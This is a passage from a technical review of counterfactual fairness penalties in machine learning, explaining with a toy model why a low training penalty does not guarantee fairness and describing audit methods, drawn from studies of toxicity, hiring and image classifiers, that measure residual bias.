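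When Troxell and colleagues trained networks to recognise smiles in photographs, the penalised models that satisfied the fairness constraints were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. They also took ordinary networks and adjusted the outputs afterwards using each person's group. These satisfied the same constraints with 81% to 89% accuracy. The constraints only required similar average scores across groups, which many accurate predictors can provide, so the training method is a likelier cause of the low accuracy than the constraints. On their loan data, small increases in λ could switch a model to predicting that every business would default, or that none would.

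Neural networks can also get stuck in local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) lists objectives with this risk among the main difficulties of fairness penalties. Some penalties introduce the risk even without a network. One example in the toy model is the squared MMD with the kernel that Kher and colleagues use, when its constant ρ is 0.01 and λ is 0.1. The best solution has a gap of about 0.005, but the penalty is nearly flat for large gaps, so there is also a local optimum with a gap of 1.89. If a developer first trains for accuracy and then adds the penalty, gradient descent with small steps starts at X and stops at the local optimum.

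Even when training at a very large λ succeeds, the model can be less fair on new data than one trained at a smaller λ. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) studies how to compress many measurements into a few without serving any group much worse than the others. On activity-monitor data, it compares λ = 0.4 with a method that considers only the worst-served group in the training data. Over 30 random splits, λ = 0.4 typically improved test results more for that group and raised overall error less. Concentrating on one measure of fairness in a limited sample can fit chance patterns in that sample.

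### When the generator understates the effect of A

So far the counterfactuals in the toy model have been correct. Now suppose the generator understates the effect of A by a fraction e = 0.2, so that switching A moves the generated X by 1.6 instead of the correct 2. The measured gap is then 2|0.8w + v|, while the true gap is still 2|w + v|.

If we force the measured gap to zero, v must equal −0.8w. The predictor becomes w(X − 0.8A), or w(U + 0.2A), so s = 0.2w and the error is

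$$(1-w)^2+(1-0.2w)^2 .$$

This is lowest at w = 1.2/1.04, or about 1.154, where the true gap is 2 × 0.2 × 1.154, or about 0.46, compared with 0.4 at w = 1. Training raises w above 1 because the historical score contains the full effect of A, and scaling up the predictor recovers more of the part that the generator misses. This reduces the error from 0.64 to about 0.62, but the penalty doesn't reflect the larger gap.

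The table shows the results for the squared penalty at different weights.

| λ | Gap with a correct generator | Measured gap with the faulty generator | True gap with the faulty generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

No λ brings the true gap below 0.46. An exact penalty does not help either. The absolute penalty makes the measured gap exactly zero from λ ≈ 0.77, and the true gap is again 0.46. For any e between 0 and 1, the limit is

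$$\text{true gap}=\frac{2e(1+e)}{1+e^2}.$$

With e = 0.5, which corresponds to the half leakage considered earlier for autoencoders, the limit is 1.2. The predictor X − 0.5A has a gap of 1, but training scales the predictor up by a factor of 1.2. If the generator instead overstates the effect of A by 20%, the model overcorrects and has a gap of 0.31 in the opposite direction.

A trade-off curve from real data does not reveal this error, because the counterfactuals used to draw it must be generated. Ma and colleagues drew their curve for the Adult income records this way. In the toy example, a developer who wanted a gap of at most 0.05 would appear to reach it at λ ≈ 7.5 when measuring with the faulty generator's counterfactuals, but the true gap there is 0.51.

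## Why a low penalty is not a guarantee

Training might end with a low penalty value, such as an average counterfactual gap of 0.01. This value covers only the people in the training data, and it relies on generated counterfactuals. A guarantee would also have to cover people outside that data.

### What a guarantee would say

A useful guarantee names the people it covers, the causal model it assumes, the largest gap it tolerates and the degree of confidence. For instance:

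*With 95% confidence, at most 1% of this lender's applicants have a counterfactual gap above 0.05, assuming that causal model M is correct.*

The percentages in such statements can mean different things. Here the 1% is a share of applicants, and the 95% allows for chance in which applicants the auditor checked. In the (ε, δ) definition from Russell and colleagues, δ reflects uncertainty about one person's background factors. In *Beyond Bounds*, Kim, Cho and Lee (2026) start from a prior, a judgement of how plausible each causal model is, and calculate the probability that a predictor is counterfactually fair, considering only causal models that fit the data. A result of 90% would not mean that the predictor treats 90% of people fairly.

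Papers also use "fair" for different requirements. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) adopts the approximate definition but calls it counterfactual fairness in its theoretical analysis, so its theorems permit gaps up to a tolerance. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a stricter definition than the original one from Kusner and colleagues. It requires equal distributions of predictions for each possible value of the background factors, while the original requires this only for each set of recorded facts. In the earlier example, where someone's prediction is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and switching A always reverses it, the predictor meets the original definition but fails the stricter one.

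Seven things can break the inference from a low training penalty to a guarantee of this kind.

### The weight is finite

With any finite λ, training can leave some unfairness in place if that improves accuracy. If the penalty is the squared gap, some gap usually remains at every λ. Ramirez and colleagues give conditions under which a fixed λ can still produce the constrained solution. The loss and the constrained quantity must both be convex, and λ must equal the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the lowest achievable loss rises as we tighten the limit on that quantity.

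For the squared gap in the toy model, the multiplier is 4.75 if the limit on the gap is 0.1 and 49.75 if the limit is 0.01. The multiplier grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. Developers rarely know the multiplier in advance, and the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights.

### Training may stop short of the best model

Results about the best possible model, such as the consistency theorem of De Lara and colleagues, don't apply to the trained model if training never reached the best one. Letting λ adjust during training doesn't remove this problem. On the cosine example from the last section, Ramirez and colleagues found that the plain version of their adjustable weight does not converge, but a damped version found the right solution at all eight limits they tried. A weight that never stops growing often means the model can't meet the limit.

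A developer can catch both of these problems by computing the final penalty. If it is low on the training data, it doesn't matter that λ was finite or that the training was imperfect. The exception is a penalty that itself depends on a search. In one version of Grari and colleagues' method, for example, an adversary looks for the values of A that change each person's prediction the most. If the adversary searches badly, the penalty can be low even though some values of A still produce large gaps.

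### An average does not cover everyone

An average gap of 0.01 allows 10% of people to have a gap of 0.1, or 1% to have a gap of 1, if everyone else has none. The share of people with a gap of at least g is at most the average gap divided by g (Markov's inequality). If we average the squared gaps instead, the share is at most that average divided by g².

For a hinge penalty with tolerance ε and average m, anyone whose gap is at least ε + t adds at least t to the total, so

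$$\text{share of people with gap}\ge \varepsilon+t\;\;\le\;\;\frac{m}{t}.$$

The table shows the largest share of people who could have a gap of each size.

| Penalty after training | Gap of 0.1 or more | Gap of 0.5 or more | Gap of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap of 0.01 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Average squared gap of 0.0001 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Average hinge of 0.01, with ε = 0.05 | 20% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

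The hinge bound says nothing about gaps just above ε, because m/t exceeds 100% when t is small.

The people with large gaps may all belong to one small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, the overall average gap can be 0.01 even when the average gap inside that group is 0.5. Averaging over several alternative values of A can also hide differences. With six racial categories, each person has five alternatives, so someone whose prediction changes by 0.5 for one alternative and not at all for the other four has an average gap of 0.1.

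The same arithmetic applies to uncertain counterfactuals. If the gap exceeds ε in 1% of possible counterfactuals, averaged over everyone, nearly 10% of people can violate the (ε, δ) condition with δ = 0.1.

A low enough average does guarantee a small gap for everyone in a finite dataset. With 10,000 people, no one's gap can be more than 10,000 times the average, so an average below 0.00001, a thousandth of the average in this example, rules out any gap above 0.1.

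### Training cases are not the population

A developer can avoid the problem with averages by counting how many people have a gap above ε. The count should use cases that were not in the training data, since training has already adjusted the model to those that were.

Suppose an auditor checks 2,000 people, drawn independently from the population, and finds no violations. If the true share of people with violations were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)²⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.15%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the share is no higher than about 0.15%. Among a million applicants, about 1,500 could still have gaps above ε. As a rule of thumb, an audit of n people that finds no violations gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is above zero for any finite n.

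The bound is much weaker for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population will have about 20 members in the audit. If none of them has a violation, the bound for that group is 14%.

The audit's bound on the violation rate also gets weaker if the developer uses the audit to choose a model. Someone who checks 20 models on the same 2,000 cases and keeps one without violations can safely claim only that its violation rate is at most 0.30%. If the lender later starts serving different customers, the bound doesn't apply to them.

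Replacing the penalty with a constraint does not help here because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, neither guarantees that fairness achieved in training will hold for new people.

### The counterfactuals may be wrong

An audit needs counterfactuals as well, and these usually come from the generator that supplied the training. If the prediction changes by at most C for each unit of change in the features, then for each person

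$$\text{true gap}\;\le\;\text{measured gap}+C\times\text{distance between true and generated counterfactual}.$$

The true gap can be as large as this limit. In the toy model, a generator that understates the effect of A by 20% gets the counterfactual X wrong by 0.4. The predictor X − 0.8A then has a measured gap of 0 and a true gap of 0.4. With real data, nobody can observe the true counterfactual, so nobody can calculate the last term.

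*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* studies how such errors reduce both fairness and accuracy. Some of these errors shrink with more data. For example, Kher and colleagues warn that errors in inferring the background factors from a finite sample can make the counterfactuals inconsistent with the causal graph, even when the networks are flexible enough to represent that graph.

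Errors from hidden common causes do not shrink with more data. Suppose growing up in a wealthy region makes people more likely to belong to the group with A = +1 and also raises their test results, X. The groups' average results differ by 2, but only half of this difference comes from A. A generator that matches the groups raises X by the full 2 when A switches from −1 to +1, so the predictor X − A has a measured gap of 0. The switch actually raises X by only 1, so the prediction falls by 1 and everyone has a true gap of 1.

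In *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) warn that hidden common causes can lead to severe violations of causal fairness. They derive bounds on how wrong causal fairness measures could be, given different sources of confounding. A developer can use such bounds to see how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a favourable result.

### The penalty may measure something else

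A penalty on direct effects, or on the distance between two groups' predictions, can be zero while everyone has a large counterfactual gap. Some penalties apply to quantities even further from the definition of counterfactual fairness. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* penalises the network's attention matrices, which determine how much it draws on each part of the input. In its experiments, fairness measures generally improved as λ rose, but anyone using the method on other data would have to measure the gap again.

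*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) penalises differences between the predictions for similar people, then measures how stable predictions are when race and gender change. On the Adult income records, stability generally improved as the penalty's weight, λ, increased, but it fell slightly at medium values. With perfect training, raising λ can't increase the penalty on the training data, but it can worsen quantities that aren't penalised, such as this stability.

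Methods that work on outcomes can also equalise groups without being fair to individuals. A 2026 abstract from MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, considers cases where an important feature between A and the outcome is unobserved. Fairness methods that bypass this feature can remove the disparity between groups but still fail to recover each person's counterfactual. A school that uses such a method to rank applicants may therefore order them unfairly.

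A group penalty of zero does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, because counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are not equivalent. In the toy example, X − A satisfies demographic parity under models 1 and 2, but it is counterfactually fair only under model 1. A paper at a leading AI conference in 2023 concluded that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva (2024), one of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, correctly rejects this conclusion in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and attributes it to misunderstandings of the definition.

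### A small gap can change a decision

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose prediction is above 0, and the toy predictor cannot use A. With the absolute penalty at λ = 1.98, the best linear predictor is 0.01X. Its gap is only 0.02, but 0.01X has the same sign as X, so the lender makes the same decisions as without a penalty. Switching A would change the decision for everyone whose U is between −1 and 1, which is 68% of people.

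The predictor X − 0.99A also has a gap of 0.02, but switching A changes the decision for only 0.8% of people, because fewer predictions lie close to the cut-off. If a person's gap is at most ε, their decision can change only if their prediction is within ε of the cut-off. A developer with a trustworthy limit on the gap can therefore count the people whose decisions could change. A heavy penalty can increase this number by moving everyone's predictions closer together.

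Since training can't easily penalise changed decisions directly, developers use a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the yes-or-no decision. Most research on how well this works concerns group fairness, but the problem is the same. Suppose that everyone in one group scores 0.1 and everyone in the other scores −0.1, with a cut-off at 0. The approval rates are 100% and 0%. The standard sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for a score s, turns these scores into 0.525 and 0.475, so the difference under the surrogate is 0.05.

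*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) pointed out that a model can satisfy a surrogate constraint without satisfying the real criterion, and derived upper and lower bounds on the real measure from the surrogate. In experiments for *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025), models trained with a sigmoid surrogate had a disparity in decisions that was far from the intended limit. With a more step-like surrogate, the disparity almost reached the limit. Rescaling the surrogates also brought the real disparity much closer to it.

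*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that a sigmoid-type surrogate guarantees fairness if its values are close enough to those of the step function it replaces. A steeper sigmoid is closer to the step. In the example above, multiplying the scores by 50 raises the surrogate difference from 0.05 to 0.99. But a very steep sigmoid is nearly flat away from the cut-off, so scores there give training almost no gradient.

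Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, establish exactly when minimising a surrogate objective leads to the right decisions. They replace both the prediction errors and the fairness term with smooth functions. Their conditions concern the slopes of these functions at the cut-off. The two functions interact, so it is not enough for each to be suitable separately. When the conditions hold, a calibration inequality limits how far the decisions can be from the best ones, given how far the surrogate objective is from its minimum.

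However, these decisions are best only for an objective that weighs errors against unfairness at a chosen λ, so they can still be unfair. The results cover demographic parity and equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people with a favourable true outcome. Neither criterion compares people with their own counterfactuals.

### GCFN, a penalty with theorems

In a preprint, Ma and colleagues describe their generative counterfactual fairness network (GCFN) as the first neural method for counterfactually fair prediction with theoretical guarantees. The abstract of the version published in 2026 is more cautious, saying that without assumptions that make the counterfactuals identifiable, no method can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness, "even with infinite data".

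GCFN divides a person's features into mediators M, which A may affect, and covariates W, which it does not affect. In a hiring example, education and work experience would be mediators if A is gender, and age would be a covariate. The method generates counterfactuals only for the mediators, using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that compete with each other:

1. The generator takes a person's W, A and M and produces one version of the mediators for each value of A.
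2. The real M replaces the version for the person's own value of A.
3. The discriminator sees W and all the versions and guesses which one is real.
4. The generator learns to make the discriminator fail. A second training term also makes it reproduce the real M for the person's own value of A.

Unlike an autoencoder, this generator does not have to infer background factors. If even an ideal discriminator can't distinguish the generated mediators from the real ones, then among people with the same covariates, the generated mediators have the same distribution as the real mediators in the other group.

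The predictor h uses W and M. It is trained to minimise

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(W,M)-h(W,\hat M_G)\big)^2\Big],$$

where M̂ with the subscript G is the counterfactual from generator G. The maximum is over all generators that do equally well in the contest with the discriminator, because the data can't show which of them is right. In practice, Ma and colleagues train ten GANs and use the largest of the ten penalties.

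They leave A out of the predictor because they argue that including it could only make predictions less fair. The toy model is a counterexample, since its fair predictor, X − A, needs A.

### What the theorems prove

The first theorem concerns the generator. With a single numerical mediator, let F be its cumulative distribution among people with covariates w and attribute a, and let F′ be the same for attribute a′. The theorem proves that a person with mediator m has one of two counterfactuals,

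$$F'^{-1}\big(F(m)\big)\quad\text{or}\quad F'^{-1}\big(1-F(m)\big),$$

and that the generator converges to one of them. These are the same-percentile and mirror-image answers given by toy models 1 and 2. The theorem requires that:

- given the covariates, no hidden factor affects both A and the mediator;
- people with every value of A exist at every value of the covariates (overlap);
- the mediator is one number, which always rises or always falls with a single background factor;
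- the generator is a smooth function and has fully succeeded against an ideal discriminator.

The second theorem concerns the predictor. Suppose again that its output changes by at most C for each unit of change in its inputs. Then, according to the preprint, the average squared gap is at most

$$C\,\mathbb{E}\big[(M'-\hat M_G)^2\big]+\max_{G}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(W,M)-h(W,\hat M_G)\big)^2\Big],$$

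where M′ is the true counterfactual mediator. The first term comes from errors in the generator and the second is the penalty.

This inequality is wrong as printed, because the proof applies the triangle inequality to squared distances. Take h = M, so that C = 1, and suppose that everyone's real mediator is 0, the generated counterfactual is 1 and the true one is 2. The true squared gap is 4, but the stated bound is 1 + 1 = 2. The bound becomes correct if we double both terms and replace C with C². The mistake is harmless if one of the generators is exactly right, because that generator's error term is zero, its penalty equals the true average squared gap, and the maximum can't be smaller than that. But the mistake matters for every generator that is only approximately right, which includes all trained ones.

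### How demanding the conditions are

The condition on hidden factors is hard to defend for many social datasets. Schröder and colleagues, two of whom also worked on GCFN, developed their bounds because most earlier work ignored the problem. When a developer isn't sure whether A affects a feature, Ma and colleagues suggest treating it as a mediator, but they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

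The condition on the mediator is also demanding. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, three of GCFN's four authors, wrote in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (2023) that methods which claim a single answer for continuous outcomes make "strong and unnatural assumptions" about the causal model. GCFN's condition is slightly weaker, because it allows two answers.

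Ma and colleagues note that with several mediators, the possible counterfactuals form a continuum instead of just two. Ten GANs can sample only a few of them. Even with one mediator, all ten may miss the right answer, because which of the two counterfactuals a GAN finds depends on its starting point and training method. If each GAN independently had a 95% chance of finding the same-percentile answer, all ten would find it about 60% of the time, and the penalty would then not account for the mirror image.

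Ma and colleagues show that, on average, the two answers differ by at most twice the mediator's standard deviation among people in the other group who have the same covariates. In the toy model this limit is 2, which is as large as the whole effect of A.

### What the experiments found

Ma and colleagues tested GCFN on simulated data, where they could compute the true counterfactuals. One dataset had 10,000 simulated people. Two others had 101,570 each and used law school variables. In these two, gender was A, residence and race were covariates, and grade average and LSAT score were mediators. The table shows the average squared distance between mediators, scaled so that the distance between real and true counterfactual mediators is 1.

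| Dataset | Real and generated | True counterfactual and generated |
|---|---|---|
| Fully simulated | 1.21 | 0.14 |
| Law school, sigmoid equations | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| Law school, sine equations | 1.06 | 0.08 |

The generator learned to produce counterfactuals instead of copying the real records, but its errors are not negligible. If we take square roots, the typical error was between 22% and 37% of the typical effect of switching A.

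These datasets also do not include the hardest case, because the random noise in the mediators has a variance of only 0.01. People with the same covariates and gender therefore have similar mediators, and the two possible counterfactuals nearly coincide. The law school versions do go beyond the theorem in other ways, since they have two mediators and use a sine function, which does not always rise or always fall with the noise.

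GCFN scored higher than all seven competing methods on the law school data, by up to about 30%. The score was accuracy minus γ times the average squared gap, with γ between 0.1 and 1. Even at γ = 1, a typical gap of 0.2 in the predicted probability lowers the score only as much as losing four percentage points of accuracy. A high score therefore doesn't show that the gaps were small.

On the Adult records, the predictions for men and women overlapped more as λ rose, up to 1,000, but this compares groups. On the COMPAS records, Ma and colleagues compared GCFN with the commercial risk score. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share labelled high-risk fell from 42.0% with the commercial score to 35.2% with GCFN. The rate of missed reoffenders rose from 26.9% to 30.3%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because that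 would require comparing GCFN with the same network trained without it.

### Which steps GCFN closes

| Possible failure | What GCFN's theorems establish |
|---|---|
| Finite weight | Open. The bound includes whatever penalty remains, and the main experiments used λ = 0.5. |
| Imperfect training | Open. The theorems assume ideal generators and a maximum over all of them. |
| Averages | Open. The bound limits only the average squared gap. |
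| New people | Open. The results describe unlimited data and give no error margin for a finite sample. |
| Wrong counterfactuals | Closed in the limit, up to the choice between two answers, if all the conditions hold. |
| Wrong quantity | Closed for predictions. If the true average squared gap is zero, the predictor is counterfactually fair. |
| Changed decisions | Open. The theorems concern predicted probabilities and not the decisions made from them. |

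GCFN's main advance is its result on counterfactuals, since the autoencoder methods have no comparable one. A developer who accepts GCFN's conditions could address several of the open steps by auditing fresh cases and counting both large gaps and changed decisions. The audit would still depend on the trained generators, and the theorems don't establish how accurate those are.

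## Measuring the bias that remains after training

Residual bias is the counterfactual gap, or other unequal treatment, that remains after training with a penalty. Since a low penalty does not show that this bias is small, the developer needs a separate audit. A good audit has six steps, all on data that training did not use:

1. Measure the gap with a generator that played no part in training.
2. Repeat the training on simulated data, where the true counterfactuals can be computed.
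3. Report the 95th percentile and the largest gap as well as the mean.
4. Count the decisions that change when A switches.
5. Test values of A that never appeared in training.
6. Compare error rates between groups.

### A second source of counterfactuals

The generator that understated the effect of A by 20% missed a gap of 0.4 in the toy predictor X − 0.8A. An auditor who measures again with an optimal-transport map will find that gap. A generator that moved X by 2.2 instead of 2 would give a gap of 0.6, which is also wrong, but the disagreement with the first result would still reveal a problem. Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence, because they can share an assumption. If both assume that people keep their rank within their group, both give X − A a gap of 0 even when model 2 is true.

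People can check counterfactual photographs. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in 720 celebrity photographs. Five annotators judged each edit, and a majority approved only 230 pairs. The researchers trained their penalised classifiers on unchecked edits from the same editor, so many of the training pairs were probably faulty too. The approved test pairs can still differ in makeup as well as sex, because the editor tended to remove makeup when it made women look like men, and the annotators' guidelines allowed this.

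An auditor testing a text classifier can swap several linked words at once, turning "She is going to church" into "He is going to temple", which single-word swaps can't produce. Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, proposes swapping such words both separately and in combination, and reports that this finds more bias. Part of the increase arises because Lohia counts a text as biased if any of its counterfactuals changes the label. A sentence with three identity words has three counterfactuals with single swaps, but seven when combinations are included. If each counterfactual changed the label by chance 5% of the time, independently, the share of such texts counted as biased would rise from 14% to 30% with no change in the classifier. Lohia also replaces some words that aren't about identity with their opposites, such as "polite" with "rude", and a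 changed label in those cases isn't evidence of bias.

### Simulated data, and a measure that holds other features fixed

With simulated data, an auditor can compare the measured gap with the true one, as Grari and colleagues did with simulated car-insurance customers. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* includes tests with noise added to the counterfactuals. An auditor can do the same to measure how quickly fairness deteriorates as the counterfactuals get worse.

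Simulated data helps an auditor measure the remaining bias only if the auditor uses the equations that generated it. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias by Treating Fairness as a Symmetry Operation* (Singh, 2026) simulates job applicants with two sensitive attributes, gender and race, each coded 0 or 1. Singh calls a classifier fair if its output stays the same when both attributes flip and the other features stay fixed, which requires no causal graph. The penalty is the average squared change in the predicted probability after the flip. On a dataset where gender also affected education and skill, the penalty reduced the average absolute change by 93.2% on test data. The loss of accuracy was around 5% across all four datasets.

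Singh acknowledges that the method ignores bias that passes through correlated features. In the published equations, changing gender from 0 to 1 directly adds 0.50 to the log-odds of being hired. It also raises education by 0.6 and skill by 8 points, unless either reaches the end of its scale. With weights of 0.70 and 0.035, these changes add 0.42 and 0.28, or 0.70 together. The measure therefore misses more than half of gender's total effect. If a classifier gives gender no weight but learns the correct weights for education and skill, switching gender would still move an applicant from a 50% chance of being hired to about 67%.

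Deleting gender and race from the inputs would reduce Singh's measure by 100%, so a 93.2% reduction is not impressive. Flipping both attributes together can also hide bias. In the same dataset, the direct effect of race is 0.375. For an applicant with gender 1 and race 0, the two changes nearly cancel, leaving a shift of 0.125 instead of the 0.875 they would produce if they added up. An auditor should also switch each attribute separately.

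Singh's measure, like the direct-effect penalty of Di Stefano and colleagues, is suitable only when effects through the other features are legitimate. If they are not, the auditor should regenerate education and skill from the simulation's equations before measuring the gap.

### The mean and the tail

Suppose that two classifiers make predictions for the same 100 people.

| | Everyone has a gap of 0.03 | 94 people have 0.01, five have 0.25 and one has 0.81 |
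|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 95th percentile | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Largest gap | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The 95th percentile can miss a small group. If only four or five people had large gaps, the 95th percentile would be 0.01. The largest gap would still reveal them, but it could come from one faulty counterfactual, so someone should read that record. The largest gap also tends to grow with the number of people tested, so the auditor should report that number too.

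Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues found this pattern in hiring in *Bias in the Tails* (2026). They gave four general-purpose language models 1,073 synthetic résumés under names typical of eight combinations of race and gender, and collected nearly a million summaries. Changing the name shifted the average length by less than one word and barely affected the average sentiment. But the last sentence of each summary, which assessed the candidate's fit for the job, sometimes changed a lot, especially with the three open-source models.

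The researchers then had two models judge candidates on a scale from 1 to 10, using summaries written by Gemma, one of the open-source models. A score of 6 or more counted as a pass.

| What the judge read | Judge | Sets of eight names with scores at least 2 points apart | Pairs of names with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full résumé | GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| Last sentence only | GPT-4o-mini | 14.0% | 8.8% |
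| Full résumé | Gemma | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Last sentence only | Gemma | 20.6% | 10.2% |

When GPT-4o-mini read only the last sentence, tests for differences between the eight groups found none, so an audit of group averages would have approved the version with the larger individual differences.

### Flipped decisions and ordinary noise

Flipped decisions should be counted separately by direction, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall approval rate. Suppose that 1,000 women apply for a loan and a lender approves 400. If they had been men, 30 of the rejected women would have been approved and 30 of the approved women would have been rejected. The approval rate is 40% either way, but 60 decisions depend on sex. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* describes a separate rate for each direction. In this example, the positive switch rate (from rejected to approved)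 is 30 out of 600, or 5%, and the negative switch rate (from approved to rejected) is 30 out of 400, or 7.5%.

With language models, some flips have little to do with A. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They recommend comparing every swap with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they applied this method to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

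Nghiem and colleagues used a different baseline, running each prompt twice with the same name. Of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large difference, 72% to 88% also differed by an unusually large amount when the name stayed the same.

These baselines help identify the cause of the flips, but they don't make the flips harmless, because a patient whose answer depends on small changes in wording still gets an arbitrary answer. If any rewording has the same effect as a gender swap, a penalty on gender swaps is the wrong remedy. The auditor should report the flip rates for both gender swaps and other rewordings.

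### Toxicity classifiers and words they had not seen

An early experiment with text classifiers shows why error rates and new values of A need separate tests. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) trained small neural networks to recognise toxic comments, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Words such as "gay" appeared relatively often in the toxic comments it was trained on.

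Their penalty, counterfactual logit pairing, works in three steps:

1. Take a comment that contains an identity word and replace the word with another one chosen at random.
2. Compute the logits of both versions.
3. Add the absolute difference between the logits to the loss, multiplied by λ.

The researchers trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured fairness on comments from another forum. They used 35 identity words in training and held out 12 others and three two-word terms for testing. They also tried blindness, which replaces each of the 35 training identity words with the same placeholder, and augmentation, which adds copies of comments with the identity words swapped to the training data and keeps the original labels.

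The mean gaps below are differences in predicted probability for short, non-toxic comments. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier labels toxic, and the true negative rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it labels non-toxic. The last two columns show the average difference in these rates between identity words. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

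| Training | Mean gap, training words | Mean gap, held-out words | Difference in true positive rates | Difference in true negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
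| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

At λ = 5, the penalty removed almost 99% of the gap on the training words but only 16% on the held-out words. Averaging over both sets could easily hide this difference. If 90% of a forum's comments used training words and 10% used held-out words, the overall mean gap would be about 0.009.

The classifier's internal representation of the words suggests why. After training at λ = 5, the vectors for identity words had an average similarity of 0.87 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with 0.25 in the ordinary classifier. The classifier had learned to treat these particular words as interchangeable, which doesn't teach it much about other words.

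The penalised classifiers caught fewer of the toxic comments that contained identity words, and at λ = 5 the difference in true positive rates rose from 0.082 to 0.112. Overall accuracy did not show this, because every method scored between 0.962 and 0.964 on the standard measure (the area under the ROC curve). The lightest penalty, λ = 0.05, was the only one that improved on the ordinary classifier in all four columns, and it also achieved most of the improvement on held-out words.

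Garg and colleagues report only averages, so nobody can tell from their results how large the worst gaps were.

### When the swapped sentence should get a different score

Requiring equal scores causes some of the lost true positives. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and a good classifier should score the two versions differently. Suppose a forum has 100 toxic comments about each of two groups, and 50 of those about the first group are toxic only because of the group they name. A classifier that ignores the group's name would miss these 50. If it caught all the others, its true positive rates would be 50% for the first group and 100% for the second, even though its counterfactual gap would be 0.

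At λ = 5, the penalised classifier missed 83 toxic comments that contained identity words and that the ordinary classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, so asymmetry explains about a third of the new mistakes. The penalty caused the other 56 on pairs that should get equal scores.

Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer, still reduced the mean gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029 with λ = 1. Training the model to treat two words as interchangeable in non-toxic comments makes it treat them as interchangeable everywhere.

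In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) penalised a pair only if a language model rated the swapped sentence at least as likely as the original. A demand that Mexicans go back to their countries, for example, remains hate speech about "Hispanics" but makes little sense about "women". On posts from the social network Gab, their classifier's F1 score, which combines missed hate speech and false alarms, was 73.3, the same as without a penalty. Penalising only non-hateful posts reduced it to 70.0. On neutral template sentences, where the swap should not matter, their method cut the average logit difference from 1.99 to 0.87.

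But the selection is unreliable. When the researchers chose which of two swaps better preserved the meaning, they agreed with the language model 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also count a smaller gap on stereotyped sentences as an improvement, although they argue that equal scores can be wrong for such sentences.

An audit should therefore compute any gap only from test pairs that deserve equal scores. For the other pairs, it should separately check that the classifier still distinguishes the two examples.

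### Error rates by group

In image classification too, a penalty can reduce flips while the gap in error rates between groups grows. Jung and colleagues penalised the difference between a network's outputs for a photograph and for its edited version. The network was trained to recognise blond hair, and A was sex. Flipped predictions fell from 10.26% to 2.53%, and accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.1%. But the largest gap in error rates between men and women with the same true hair colour rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points.

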